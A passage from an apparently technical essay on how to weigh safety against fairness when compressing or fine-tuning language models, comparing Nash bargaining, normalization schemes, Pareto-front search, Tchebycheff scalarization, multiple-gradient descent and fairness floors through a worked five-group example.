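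Both NSDS and *AlignQuant* combine technical criteria, not alignment properties. One NSDS score reflects how extreme a matrix's outlying parameters are, and the other its structure. Both are meant to predict the general damage from quantization. Zhang and colleagues report that at an average of 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.2% with their method on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, against 41.9% for the best of the competing methods they list. That comparison covers the whole method, so it can't isolate the effect of the aggregation rule. It also offers little guidance on combining safety and fairness scores, which predict different harms that someone has to weigh against each other.

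### Multiplying the benefits

Another approach is to multiply the properties' total benefits instead of adding them. For the Pareto-optimal pairs in the example, the products are 17 for AB, 65 for AC, 100 for AE, 65 for CE and 17 for DE. The highest product among the other pairs is 81, for AD and BE. Multiplying every fairness score by ten multiplies every product by ten, so AE has the highest product at any scale.

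This is the Nash bargaining solution, which comes from the theory of how players with different interests might reach an agreement. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, set out the four axioms behind it:

- **Pareto optimality:** the players settle on a Pareto-optimal agreement.
- **Symmetry:** the order of the players makes no difference.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that the players would not have chosen leaves the choice unchanged.
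- **Invariance to affine transformations:** multiplying a player's scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the choice unchanged.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four when the possible outcomes form a convex set, one without gaps or dents. Ten separate pairs don't form such a set, but the pairs and their random mixtures together do, and AE still has the largest product.

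The solution, AE, is proportionally fair, meaning that switching to any other option gives a negative average percentage change in the scores. Moving to AB raises safety by 70% and lowers fairness by 90%, while moving to AC raises safety by 30% and lowers fairness by 50%.

The rule multiplies the players' gains over a disagreement point, the outcome that applies if they fail to agree. The products above assume that this point is zero for both properties, as when no group is protected. Suppose instead that the disagreement point is to protect B alone, which gives 8 points of safety and none of fairness. The gains are then 9 and 1 for AB, 5 and 5 for AC, and 2 and 10 for AE, so AC has the largest product, 25. The rule frees the engineer from choosing a unit, but the choice of disagreement point can matter just as much.

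The product is also harder to maximize than a sum, because how much another point of fairness adds depends on how much fairness the selection already has. An engineer who picked the best single group first would choose C, which has a product of 16, compared with 9 for A or E, but the best pair that includes C reaches only 65. Checking all ten pairs is easy with five groups, but a model with thousands of tiles needs an approximate search.

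Objective weights also work differently here. An engineer can favour safety by raising its total to a power. Squaring the total still selects AE and cubing it selects AC, whereas doubling safety's weight in the sum selected AB.

Navon and colleagues apply the rule to training. Each task is a player, and at each step the players bargain over the direction in which to change the parameters, with no change as the disagreement point. Navon and colleagues call invariance the only "non-natural" axiom for this use, because it means ignoring the lengths of the tasks' gradients. They defend it on the practical ground that one large gradient can otherwise dominate the update.

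On a benchmark for predicting 11 properties of molecules, one shared model performed worse than separate models for each property. It was worse by an average of 178% with a plain sum, 78% with a simpler scale-invariant method and 62% with Nash bargaining. But when Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*, the figures were 165% for Nash bargaining and 167% for the plain sum. The original advantage of Nash bargaining may therefore depend on details of the training set-up.

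### Logarithms and gradient directions

Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms. A logarithm turns multiplication by c into the addition of ln c, and an added constant has no effect on which option is best. In *SIMS*, Chen and colleagues prove a related result for a particular family of rules. They start with a measure of how far a model is from being Pareto optimal. For a model with losses Lᵢ, it is the largest improvement that some alternative with losses Lᵢ′ offers on every task at once:

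largest value, over all alternatives, of the smallest ψ(Lᵢ) − ψ(Lᵢ′).

Here ψ is an increasing function, the same for every task. The theorem is that rescaling the losses makes no difference only if ψ is a logarithm, up to constants that don't affect the result.

The proof uses a case where one task determines the smallest improvement. Invariance then requires ψ(cx) − ψ(cy) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) for all positive x, y and c. Setting y = 1 and writing f(x) for ψ(x) − ψ(1) gives f(cx) = f(x) + f(c). The only smooth increasing functions with this property are logarithms. The theorem doesn't cover rules outside this family, such as ranks.

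The measure also does not rank Pareto-optimal options. It is zero whenever no alternative is better on every task at once, so all five Pareto-optimal pairs in the example would tie. In training, which one the model reaches depends on where it starts and the path the optimization takes.

Chen and colleagues tested this approach on an artificial two-task problem with seven loss ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. The variance of the final results was 57.3 for an equally weighted sum and 0.02 for SIMS. A simpler method that combines the losses geometrically also had a variance of 0.02, but in a related test it settled on solutions away from the Pareto front, so a scale-invariant method can give consistent results that are still suboptimal.

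On images of street scenes, where one model had to identify objects and estimate depth, the plain sum scored slightly higher than SIMS at identifying objects (88.2 against 87.9), but its relative depth error was much larger (41.3 against 24.9).

Chen and colleagues also compared the logarithm with ordinary normalization on indoor scenes. On the same measure, average performance with raw losses was 2.8% below that of the logarithmic version. Dividing by a reference loss removed more than half of this shortfall, reducing it to between 0.4% and 1.2%, depending on whether the reference came from an early stage of training, the previous pass through the data or a running average.

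Murthy and colleagues go further and ask for invariance to any increasing transformation of a loss, such as taking its fourth power or exponential when the loss is positive. Their method, DiBS-MTL, uses only the direction of each task's gradient. An increasing transformation multiplies the gradient by a positive number, which changes its length but not its direction. The simplest version scales each gradient to length one and adds the results.

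They tested this version on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, with the reward for one task transformed in each run. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

| Transformed task | DiBS-MTL | FAMO | Plain sum | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Reaching | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.48 | training failed |
| Opening a window | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.20 | training failed |
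| Inserting a peg | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.23 | training failed |

FAMO adjusts the tasks' weights during training. DiBS-MTL held up best under all three transformations but did worse than Nash bargaining on the original rewards. Its drop to 0.70 in the last row shows that its invariance was incomplete in practice. Murthy and colleagues point out that transforming a reward in reinforcement learning doesn't simply transform the loss.

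They attribute the advantage over Nash bargaining to the fact that Nash bargaining is invariant only to affine transformations. The rule does have that limit when applied to whole losses, but Navon and colleagues apply it to a linear approximation at each step, where an increasing transformation again only multiplies the gradient by a positive number. An exact solution should therefore give the same direction before and after the transformation. The failures may have come from the approximate solver or from unstable training.

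The same idea applies to compression. Scaling an example's gradient to length one before squaring its entries is equivalent to dividing its squared-gradient scores by their total, because the squared entries of a length-one gradient add up to one. Averaging the scaled scores across examples gives scores that no increasing transformation of the loss can change. But every example then counts equally, however sensitive the model is to it.

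### Probability as a common unit

In some forms of fine-tuning, each property has a reward model that scores the language model's responses. The usual kind learns from pairs of responses that people have compared, and the difference between two rewards gives the log-odds that people would prefer one response to the other. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use this to put properties on a common scale. They call a response "good" on a property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and replace the reward R with

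log σ(R − R(reference)),

where σ is the sigmoid function. This is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Adding the transformed rewards multiplies the probabilities, so the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every property.

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, while another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. Their raw rewards, measured from the reference, add up to 4.39 for both responses, because the second response's high score on the second property offsets its low score on the first. The probability of being good on both properties is 81% for the first response and 45% for the second, so the transformed sum favours the first.

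This interpretation requires judgements about different properties to be independent once the prompt and response are fixed. It would fail if, for example, people who considered a response harmful tended to rate it less helpful for that reason. The interpretation also depends on the references. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used the reward at the 85th percentile. With a much weaker reference for helpfulness, nearly every response would count as helpful, and helpfulness would have little influence on training.

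Wang and colleagues report that the transformation improved both helpfulness and harmlessness at every strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. GDPO, another fine-tuning method, instead normalizes rewards during training. Neither approach applies directly to importance scores, which don't compare responses.

### Whether any scale is neutral

Every method so far depends on a judgement about what should count equally: total importance, standard deviations, percentage gains or the chance of beating a reference. Economists faced the same difficulty when they tried to add up utilities, the numbers that represent people's preferences. One proposal, the zero-one rule, gives each person's worst option a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen called the argument that this is fair "dubious", because other systems are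 just as symmetrical, such as giving the worst option 0 and making the values of all the options add up to 1.

The two systems can lead to different selections. Suppose only D and E mattered for fairness in the five-group example, with their usual scores of 8 and 9. Under the zero-one rule, the engineer divides each property's scores by 9 and protects A and E. Under Sen's alternative, the engineer divides safety by 22 and fairness by 17, which gives fairness more influence, and protects D and E. The scores alone give no reason to prefer either system.

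Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that the choice need not be arbitrary. They mainly discuss moral uncertainty. Someone unsure which moral theory is right might multiply each theory's evaluation of an action by their confidence in the theory and add the results. But the theories have no common unit, which is also the problem with adding importance scores. They suggest, more tentatively, that their methods could also combine goods that may have no common measure, such as human wellbeing and the environment. Safety and fairness could be another such pair.

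Their standard, "equal say", is that theories a person is equally confident in should have equal influence over the person's decisions. They use it to argue against the zero-one rule. In one case, Sophie has 1% confidence in a theory that forbids all lies and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony. The zero-one rule treats a lie under the first theory as being as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the second. Under that rule, Sophie should refuse to lie to a murderer to save her family, even though she is almost certain that the lie is right.

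To make equal say precise, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure a theory's influence by its distance from a theory that rates all options equally and so has no influence. With straight-line distance, this influence is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so equal say means equal variance, as with z-scores. Defining distance as the sum of the absolute differences leads instead to the mean distance from the median, and using only the largest difference leads back to the zero-one rule.

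They also consider voting power, which is how much a small increase in confidence in a theory would affect decisions. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, the method should equalize the average difference between two options. If the size of the resulting improvement matters too, the method should again equalize variance. Because both arguments support variance, they tentatively conclude that it is the best of these methods.

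A collaborator on this work writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled way to normalize each theory separately had "failed" in a certain sense. The essay classes the Nash solution as a collective normalization, which sets the scales by considering all the utilities together. Near AE in the five-group example, a point of safety and a point of fairness each add about a tenth to the logarithm of the product. If the fairness scores were ten times as large, a point of fairness would add only a hundredth. The Nash solution needs no common unit at the start, but it still implies a rate of exchange between the properties.

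Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also discuss a more basic objection, that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, so a theory's scores should be small when the decision matters little under that theory. This applies even more clearly to alignment properties. Where compression barely changes fairness, as in most of the 4-bit tests by Al Hakim and colleagues, giving fairness the same variance as safety would magnify small changes. If the fairness scores in the example were a tenth as large in terms of harm, normalization would still select AE over AB, giving up 7 points of safety to gain 0.9 of fairness.

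Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that finding out how theories really compare is different from choosing a workable convention when no such fact exists. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. When there is no fact to find, they argue, people need some principled scale to make rational choices at all. This reply is weaker for an engineer, who can often learn something about the actual harms by testing the compressed model.

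Anyone who normalizes the scores must choose which set of options to normalize over. Calculating a new scale for each decision can produce cycles. Suppose three properties have objective weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and each decision is between two groups, only one of which the engineer can protect. From best to worst, the groups rank Z, Y, X on the first property, X, Z, Y on the second, and Y, X, Z on the third. With only two options, normalization keeps which group scores higher on each property but discards the size of the gap. Y then beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4, so no group is the best choice overall.

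Setting a new scale for each decision can leave every property worse off after a series of decisions. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that variance normalization and ranking can both recommend sequences of choices that are worse according to every theory than the opposite choices. Suppose an engineer compressing a model weights three properties equally and chooses between two options in each of three layers, using either method to rescale the scores each time. In each layer, one option scores 1 point higher than the other on two properties and 10 points lower on the third, and the property that loses is different each time. Rescaling makes the three differences count equally, so the engineer picks that option in every layer, and each property ends up 8 points worse off than under the opposite choices. A single scale for the whole model avoids this, because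 the loss of 10 then outweighs the two gains of 1.

A more direct solution is to estimate how much the model's behaviour changes with each point of a score. Suppose tests suggest that a point of safety prevents three harmful answers in every 10,000 and a point of fairness prevents two stereotyped ones. If the engineer considers the two kinds of answer equally bad, r is 2/3 and the engineer chooses A and B. This conversion will be rough, since importance scores predict behaviour imperfectly. But the value judgement is now a comparison of harmful and stereotyped answers, so people outside the project can understand and dispute it.

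## Finding the Pareto front and choosing from it

To put scores on a common scale, the engineer must decide how much fairness is worth before knowing what the budget allows. The engineer could instead work out the available trade-offs first and let a decision-maker choose among them. This postpones the problem of units, because the Pareto front doesn't depend on them. If every fairness score in the five-group example were ten times as large, the same five pairs would be Pareto optimal. Looking at the front first also reveals options that a weighted sum wouldn't select under any objective weights.

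### Options that no weighted sum selects

To select the Pareto-optimal pair AC, a weighted sum would have to rank C above both B and E. If r is again the weight of fairness relative to safety, the totals are 8 for B, 4 + 4r for C and 1 + 9r for E. C beats B only if r is above 1, and it beats E only if r is below 0.6, so no value of r works. A weighted sum cannot select CE either, because C would have to beat both D, which requires r below 1, and A, which requires r above 5/3. That leaves AB, AE and DE as the only pairs a weighted sum can select.

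On a graph of safety against fairness, maximizing a weighted sum means sliding a straight line outwards until it touches the last available point. AC has 13 points of safety and 5 of fairness, but the line joining AB to AE passes through 6.1 points of fairness at the same level of safety, so no choice of weights selects AC. *Divide and Learn* (2026) notes that a weighted sum can recover only Pareto-optimal points on the convex hull, the outer boundary formed by straight lines between the extreme points. On a front that curves inwards all the way, it finds only the two ends, according to a survey by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*.

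The dent also makes the selection jump from AB to AE when r rises from 0.77 to 0.78, a loss of 7 points of safety for a gain of 9 in fairness. An engineer who wanted to give up only 4 points of safety could do so with AC, but no objective weight selects it.

How much this matters depends on how finely the engineer can divide the parameters. Suppose each group consisted of two identical halves. Protecting all of A, half of B and half of E would give 13.5 points of safety and 5.5 of fairness, which is better than AC on both. The engineer can select this combination with a weighted sum, because B and E have equal totals when r is 7/9.

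More generally, if benefits add up and the groups are equal in size, raising r changes the selection by swapping one group at a time. Any Pareto-optimal option that the sum misses lies between two neighbouring selections that differ by one swap. With thousands of small tiles, a swap changes very little, so the sum misses almost nothing. The gaps are wider when the engineer assigns precision to a few large blocks, and interactions between parameters can create dents in the Pareto front that smaller groups don't remove.

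### When tasks compete for a network's capacity

Training can also produce a front with points that no weighted sum reaches. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* for a simple linear network trained with squared error to predict k quantities from the same inputs. A shared layer reduces each input to q numbers, and each task makes its own prediction from those numbers.

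If q is at least k, the shared layer can represent every task's best predictor. All tasks can then reach their lowest loss at once, so the front is a single point, and minimizing any weighted sum of the losses finds it. The same is true of non-linear networks that are wide enough.

If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for capacity. When q = 1, the shared layer can represent only one direction, s. If ŷᵢ is the vector of best linear predictions for task i, the network's success on that task is (ŷᵢ·s)², the squared projection of ŷᵢ onto s. Squaring removes the projection's sign, and each pattern of signs across the tasks produces its own curved surface of possible results. Reversing all the signs changes nothing, so there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ surfaces, or four for three tasks. A balanced Pareto-optimal result can lie in a valley where surfaces meet. Moving out of the valley along one of the surfaces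 then improves the weighted sum, whatever the weights, so maximizing the sum never produces that result.

The theorem gives the condition for a sum to reach the whole front. For q = 1, it must be possible to flip the signs of some tasks' predictions so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. A similar condition applies when q = k − 1. The proof that these conditions are necessary also assumes that the front is connected and that the problem points don't lie on its edge. Hu and colleagues show that in a simple random model, the q = 1 condition becomes exponentially less likely to hold as tasks are added.

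With two tasks, however, flipping one sign is always enough, so the theorem gives no reason to distrust a sum of safety and fairness alone. With three tasks it may not be, because if all three are negatively correlated with one another, flipping the sign of one reverses two of the correlations but leaves the third negative.

Hu and colleagues tested such a case on robot-arm data, using a network with q = 1 to predict three torques. They tried 100,000 random sets of objective weights. The solutions clustered where the network predicted one or two torques well and left much of the balanced middle of the front empty. Two versions of multiple-gradient descent, explained below, found solutions in that middle.

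Language models are far from this setting. They are non-linear, and tests of their safety and fairness use different prompts, whereas the theorem assumes shared inputs. The theorem also covers only the narrowest shared layer and the one just short of sufficient width. It shows that minimizing a weighted sum can miss balanced options when capacity is scarce, but not how often this happens in a model with billions of parameters. Hu and colleagues also cite experiments in which well-tuned sums matched or beat more specialized methods, and they say existing theory doesn't explain this success.

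They also propose filling in the dents by choosing at random between two networks for each input. The average results then lie on the straight line between those of the two networks. In the five-group example, using AB for three-sevenths of requests and AE for the rest would average 13 points of safety and 6.1 of fairness, better than AC. But a device that ran both versions would need A, B and E at 16 bits, which is over the budget.

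Fine-tuning allows more of this mixing, because a language model already samples its responses at random. In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite a proof that a weighted sum can recover the whole front if training can reach every rule for assigning probabilities to actions. They consider this assumption too strong for practice, and it is especially doubtful when training can change only a few parameters.

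### Tchebycheff scalarization

Scalarization means turning several objectives into one number to be optimized, as a weighted sum does. Tchebycheff scalarization instead measures how far each property falls short of an ideal value, multiplies each shortfall by an objective weight, and minimizes the largest result:

largest value, over all properties i, of aᵢ(zᵢ − uᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the total benefit for property i, zᵢ the ideal value and aᵢ the objective weight. The ideal value is usually the best that any option achieves on that property alone, which is 17 for both properties in the example. With weights of 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for fairness, the method selects AC:

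| Protected pair | Weighted safety shortfall | Weighted fairness shortfall | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| AC | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AE | 5.25 | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| CE | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| DE | 12 | 0 | 12 |

A weighted sum with the same weights would select AB. In the Tchebycheff method, the engineer uses the weights to set how the shortfalls are shared, so weights of 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for fairness mean accepting a shortfall in fairness three times as large as the one in safety. Any safety weight between about 0.63 and 0.8 selects AC, and any between about 0.2 and 0.37 selects CE, so the method can select any of the five pairs.

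Chen and colleagues state the general theorem that an option is weakly Pareto optimal if and only if some set of weights makes it a best choice under this method. Weakly Pareto optimal means that no alternative is better on every property, but an alternative may still be better on one property and equal on the rest. *GPTailor* (2025), which searches for ways to prune language models, adds a small multiple of the weighted sum to the maximum for stability. The extra term also breaks such ties in favour of the better option.

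The method still depends on the scale of the scores. If every fairness score were ten times as large, the weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would select CE. The method also makes selection harder, since the engineer can no longer score each group separately and take the highest totals. For simplicity, *Divide and Learn* uses plain weighted sums for its knapsack and routing problems, and reserves Tchebycheff scalarization for designing hardware and software together.

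Training raises a further difficulty, because the maximum has sharp corners where its gradient is undefined. To make the remaining error ten times smaller, an optimizer may need about a hundred times as many steps. A smooth version replaces the maximum with

μ log Σ exp(aᵢ(zᵢ − uᵢ)/μ),

which approaches the maximum as μ shrinks. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for allocating resources, this version was the most robust on fronts with deep dents. It required a running estimate of the ideal point, which is not known in advance in reinforcement learning.

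### Multiple-gradient descent

During fine-tuning, an engineer can look for a change that improves every property at once. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) does this at each training step by choosing the direction in which the smallest improvement is as large as possible. This is equivalent to finding the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients and moving the parameters in the opposite direction. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted the algorithm to deep networks.

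For two gradients g₁ and g₂, the shortest vector has a closed form:

d = γg₁ + (1 − γ)g₂, where γ = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / |g₁ − g₂|².

If γ falls below 0 or above 1, the algorithm uses 0 or 1 instead.

Suppose g₁ = (10, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1). Then γ = 1/101 and d is about (0.10, 0.99), which points almost exactly along the smaller gradient. A step of small size η against d lowers each loss by about 0.99η. Stepping against the plain sum, (10, 1), would lower the first loss a hundred times as fast as the second. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the losses fall at the same rate whenever every gradient has a weight strictly between 0 and 1.

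What counts as equal progress depends on the units used for each loss. Multiplying the first loss by ten would reduce its weight in the average from 1/101 to 1/10,001. In MGDA, unlike in a sum, scaling up a loss reduces its influence over the direction.

A gradient may also be small because a property has little room to improve. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) gives an example with two losses that can both be minimized at the same point. MGDA reached a curve on which the second loss was at its minimum. The second loss's gradient vanished there, so MGDA gave that loss nearly all the weight and stalled, even though the first loss could still fall. An equally weighted sum reached the shared minimum in 1,201 steps. Similarly, a model that already refuses harmful requests reliably might have a very small safety gradient, and MGDA would then do little to improve its fairness.

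A common remedy is to scale each gradient to length one, as DiBS-MTL does. In the numerical example, this gives the two directions equal weight and lowers the losses by 5η and 0.5η. Vári-Kakas and colleagues instead divide each gradient by its loss when calculating the weights, which gives more influence to objectives that seem further from their best value. In their test, scaling to length one took 319 steps and their method took 265.

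MGDA finds a single solution without using the decision-maker's preferences. Li and colleagues therefore offer a second version of their method, which multiplies each objective's unit-length gradient by the user's weight for that objective and adds the results. Other methods confine each training run to a chosen region of the front, so that several runs give a range of options.

Finding the direction also takes a lot of compute and memory, since each property needs a separate gradient. Li and colleagues save memory by using gradients from the last layer only. MGDA's guarantees depend on gradients computed on all the data, whereas ordinary training estimates them from small batches. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) reduces the noise in these estimates by using a moving average of recent gradients.

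### Searching over compression settings

Compression settings are discrete, such as 3 or 4 bits, so an engineer can't optimize them with ordinary gradient descent. The engineer can instead try many combinations and keep the best. *AMQ* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2025) chooses 2, 3 or 4 bits for each of the 224 linear layers in Llama-2-7B, which gives 3²²⁴ combinations, more than 10¹⁰⁶.

They make the search feasible in four steps:

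1. They reduce one layer at a time to 2 bits while the others stay at 4. Layers that do more than twice the median damage keep 4 bits throughout the search, which applies to only 4 of the 224.
2. They prepare a 2-bit, 3-bit and 4-bit copy of every layer in advance with a simple quantization method, so that they can assemble any combination quickly.
3. They measure a few hundred combinations and train a small model to predict the quality of others.
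4. A genetic algorithm searches for combinations with high predicted quality and few bits. They measure the promising ones, retrain the predictor and repeat.

Lee and colleagues then apply the chosen bit-widths with a better but slower quantization method. They prove that this leaves the front unchanged if all combinations rank in the same order under both methods. At an average of 3 bits, the resulting model scored 65.6% across six general-ability tests, compared with 63.6% for the competing method BitStack and 70.5% for the uncompressed model.

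*InferOpt* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) searches over other settings that save resources when a model runs, such as how much of the model's stored record of earlier text each layer keeps. When the model kept about 32% of the middle of that record, the allocation that the search found scored 3.2 to 6.1 points higher on long-text tasks than an equal allocation across layers. Both scored well below the 43.8 points that the model reached with its full record.

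Evenly spaced objective weights are a poor way to explore a front. In the five-group example, an engineer who tried safety weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would select DE five times, AE once and AB five times. For smooth fronts, *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) spaces the solutions evenly instead. It estimates s(w), the distance travelled along the front as the objective weight rises from 0 to w, and chooses weights for which s(w)/s(1) is 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. Its guarantee requires the problem to become convex after a change of variables, in which case a weighted sum can reach the whole front. What counts as even spacing also depends on the units of the two axes.

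*AMQ* and *InferOpt* each weigh a single measure of quality against resource use. During its search, *AMQ* measures quality by how closely the compressed model's predictions match the original's on Wikipedia text. This text contains few harmful requests, so a model could do well on the measure even if its answers to such requests changed. *On-the-Fly Adaptation to Quantization* (Ye, Tang and Ngai, 2025) also weighs only two quantities, task performance and average bits.

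*FairCompressAgent* (Guo and Shi, 2026) comes closer to a search over alignment properties. It compresses a network that diagnoses skin disease, treating accuracy, fairness and storage as separate objectives, and uses a language model to plan which of 40 configurations to test. But the network classifies images, and the search doesn't measure safety. *MoMHa* (2026) treats safety as a separate objective, alongside accuracy and the number of tokens used, but it searches over the instructions and tools that surround a language model and doesn't compress the model itself. None of these searches compresses a language model with safety and fairness as separate objectives.

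Such a search might reveal less conflict than the five-group example suggests. The configuration that Guo and Shi's method selected had the smallest fairness gap of all 40. It also needed 59.5% less storage than the original network and was slightly more precise. *Harmony Harness* (2026), another search over the software around a model, likewise found narrow fronts. In one test, a single candidate was best on both objectives. In that case, a weighted sum and a Tchebycheff score select the same option.

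### Cost, noise and the final choice

Each added property makes a front harder to map. With objective weights in steps of 0.1 that add up to 1, there are 11 combinations for two properties, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Each combination may require a new selection and round of tests. The front also grows, because an option needs to excel in only one respect to stay on it. If the five-group example had a third property on which only D scored, even a single point, AD and CD would also become Pareto optimal.

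Testing every candidate fully takes too much compute, so searches rely on small samples or predictions, which can put the wrong candidates on the front. In one *InferOpt* experiment, Chen and colleagues ranked settings on 384 questions and then on 768 new ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.59, and 80% of the settings that had appeared to be on the front stayed there.

The differences between options can be small. Guo and Shi's selected configuration reduced the fairness gap from 0.225 to 0.217 on the validation images. On the test images, the uncompressed network's gap was 0.265, so changing the images changed the gap almost five times as much as compression did. The selected configuration kept a small advantage on the test images, at 0.256. Safety tests are also noisy. If a model gives harmful answers to 7% of 300 prompts, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points,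 so options that differ by a point or two may be impossible to tell apart. Searching through many options makes this worse, because those that score best were often lucky in the test. Retesting the finalists on new prompts reduces the problem.

Even when the front is accurate, someone still has to choose a model from it. *GPTailor* reports results for three configurations picked at random from its front, which is enough to evaluate a search method but not to choose a model for release. *MOAE* (2026), a search method for AI agents, keeps the options that no other option beats and applies the user's preference only at deployment.

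Waiting lets people judge consequences instead of abstract weights. Suppose again that each point of safety prevents three harmful answers in every 10,000 and each point of fairness prevents two stereotyped ones. Moving from AB to AC then means 12 more harmful answers and 8 fewer stereotyped ones, and moving from AC to AE means 9 more harmful answers and 10 fewer stereotyped ones. Someone who always trades the two at the same rate would never prefer AC to both alternatives, so they lose nothing by using a weighted sum. Someone might prefer AC if their rate changes, for example because the first reductions in stereotyping matter most to them or because they consider anything below 5 points of fairness unacceptable.

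## Setting a minimum for each property

If someone sets a minimum of 5 points for fairness, no gain in safety can make up for falling below it. A weighted sum can't express such a limit, because when every weight is positive, a large enough gain in one property outweighs any loss in another. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object that a high score on one value can therefore hide a critical violation of another. They describe a hospital compliance lead who wants a quick briefing for the board about a suspected data leak, and they treat patient privacy as a condition the briefing must meet, however useful it would be.

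*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) turns this idea into a procedure that discards every option that breaks a constraint, then picks the best of the rest. It suggests treating matters such as privacy, legality and severe safety risks as constraints, and helpfulness and style as preferences. The argument for a minimum is strongest where falling below it has consequences of a different kind, such as breaking a law, and weak where each point on the scale matters about as much as the one before.

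### Four rules

An engineer can protect a minimum in several ways, which lead to different selections in the five-group example:

| Rule | What the engineer must specify | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize safety with at least 4 points of fairness | a floor | AC |
| Maximize safety, using fairness only to break ties | an order of priority | AB |
| Maximize the lower of the two totals | a common scale | AE |
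| Reserve one of the two places for each property | shares of the budget | AE |

The floor rules out only AB. Of the nine remaining pairs, AC has the most safety, so the engineer selects it, which no weighted sum could do. A floor of 6 would select AE, a floor of 11 would select CE and a floor of 14 would select DE, so a suitable floor can select any of the five Pareto-optimal pairs. Safety and fairness also don't need to be on a common scale. If every fairness score were ten times as large, the engineer would set the floor at 40 instead of 4 and still select AC.

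Under strict priority, the second property almost never affects the choice, because exact ties on the first are rare. Strict priority also handles small risks badly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a robot whose first rule is not to kill. Driving always carries some chance of a fatal accident, so a literal reading of the rule might forbid the robot to drive.

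Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *SPA*, apply a priority order to fine-tuning. Their method trains a model on pairs of its own answers and prefers the more harmless one, or the more helpful one if both are equally harmless. On WildGuard, a set of safety prompts, their version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.85 for harmlessness and 6.22 for helpfulness. A version trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning scored 9.79 for harmlessness, but its helpfulness fell from 6.09 before training to 3.20. A strict priority order would still rank this second model higher. Huang and colleagues' definition of priority avoids this by setting a minimum for harmlessness, above which helpfulness counts.

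The worst-off rule selects AE because neither of its totals is below 10. But this choice depends on the units. If the fairness scores were ten times as large, the lower total would be 10 for AE and 13 for AC, so the engineer would select AC.

Reserved places avoid this problem, since A ranks first for safety and E first for fairness in any units. But they can leave out groups that serve both properties well. If C had 8 points for each, the reserved places would still go to A and E, for totals of 10 in safety and 10 in fairness, although A and C would give 17 and 9. Reserving a share of the budget for a property also doesn't guarantee any particular result for it.

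### How a floor becomes an objective weight

The usual way to enforce a floor brings objective weights back. Let S and F be the total benefits for safety and fairness. To maximize S while keeping F at 4 or more, an algorithm can maximize

S + λ(F − 4),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or positive. For a fixed λ, this ranks the options exactly as a weighted sum in which fairness counts λ times as much as safety. But the engineer chooses only the floor, and the algorithm finds λ by repeating the update

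new λ = λ + η(4 − F), or 0 if the result is negative.

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. Fairness below the floor raises λ, and fairness above it lowers λ.

If the problem is convex and some option exceeds the fairness floor, there is a weight λ on fairness at which the safest option that meets the floor also has the highest weighted sum of safety and fairness. Setting a floor is therefore like choosing a weight, except that the weight depends on the data. The value of λ also shows how much safety would be lost by requiring another point of fairness.

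In a discrete choice, there may be no such λ. Suppose the algorithm starts at λ = 0 with η = 0.1. It selects AB, whose fairness of 1 raises λ to 0.3, and keeps selecting AB until λ reaches 0.9. It then selects AE, whose fairness of 10 lowers λ to 0.3. From then on, it repeatedly selects AB twice and then AE once. Fairness averages exactly 4 over each cycle, but AB falls below the floor, AE gives up more safety than necessary, and the algorithm never selects AC.

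Smaller groups of parameters narrow this gap, as they do for weighted sums generally. An engineer can also finish with a search over discrete options. *GAMMA* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of the Lagrangian method to learn which modules benefit most from extra bits, then uses integer programming to find an assignment that fits the budget exactly. Its constraint limits the average number of bits, but the same final step could enforce a fairness floor.

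The more freely training can set the probabilities of responses, the closer fine-tuning comes to the convex case. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries, includes a theorem that the gap between the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version depends mainly on how far the model is from being able to set those probabilities with complete freedom.

### Between the average and the worst case

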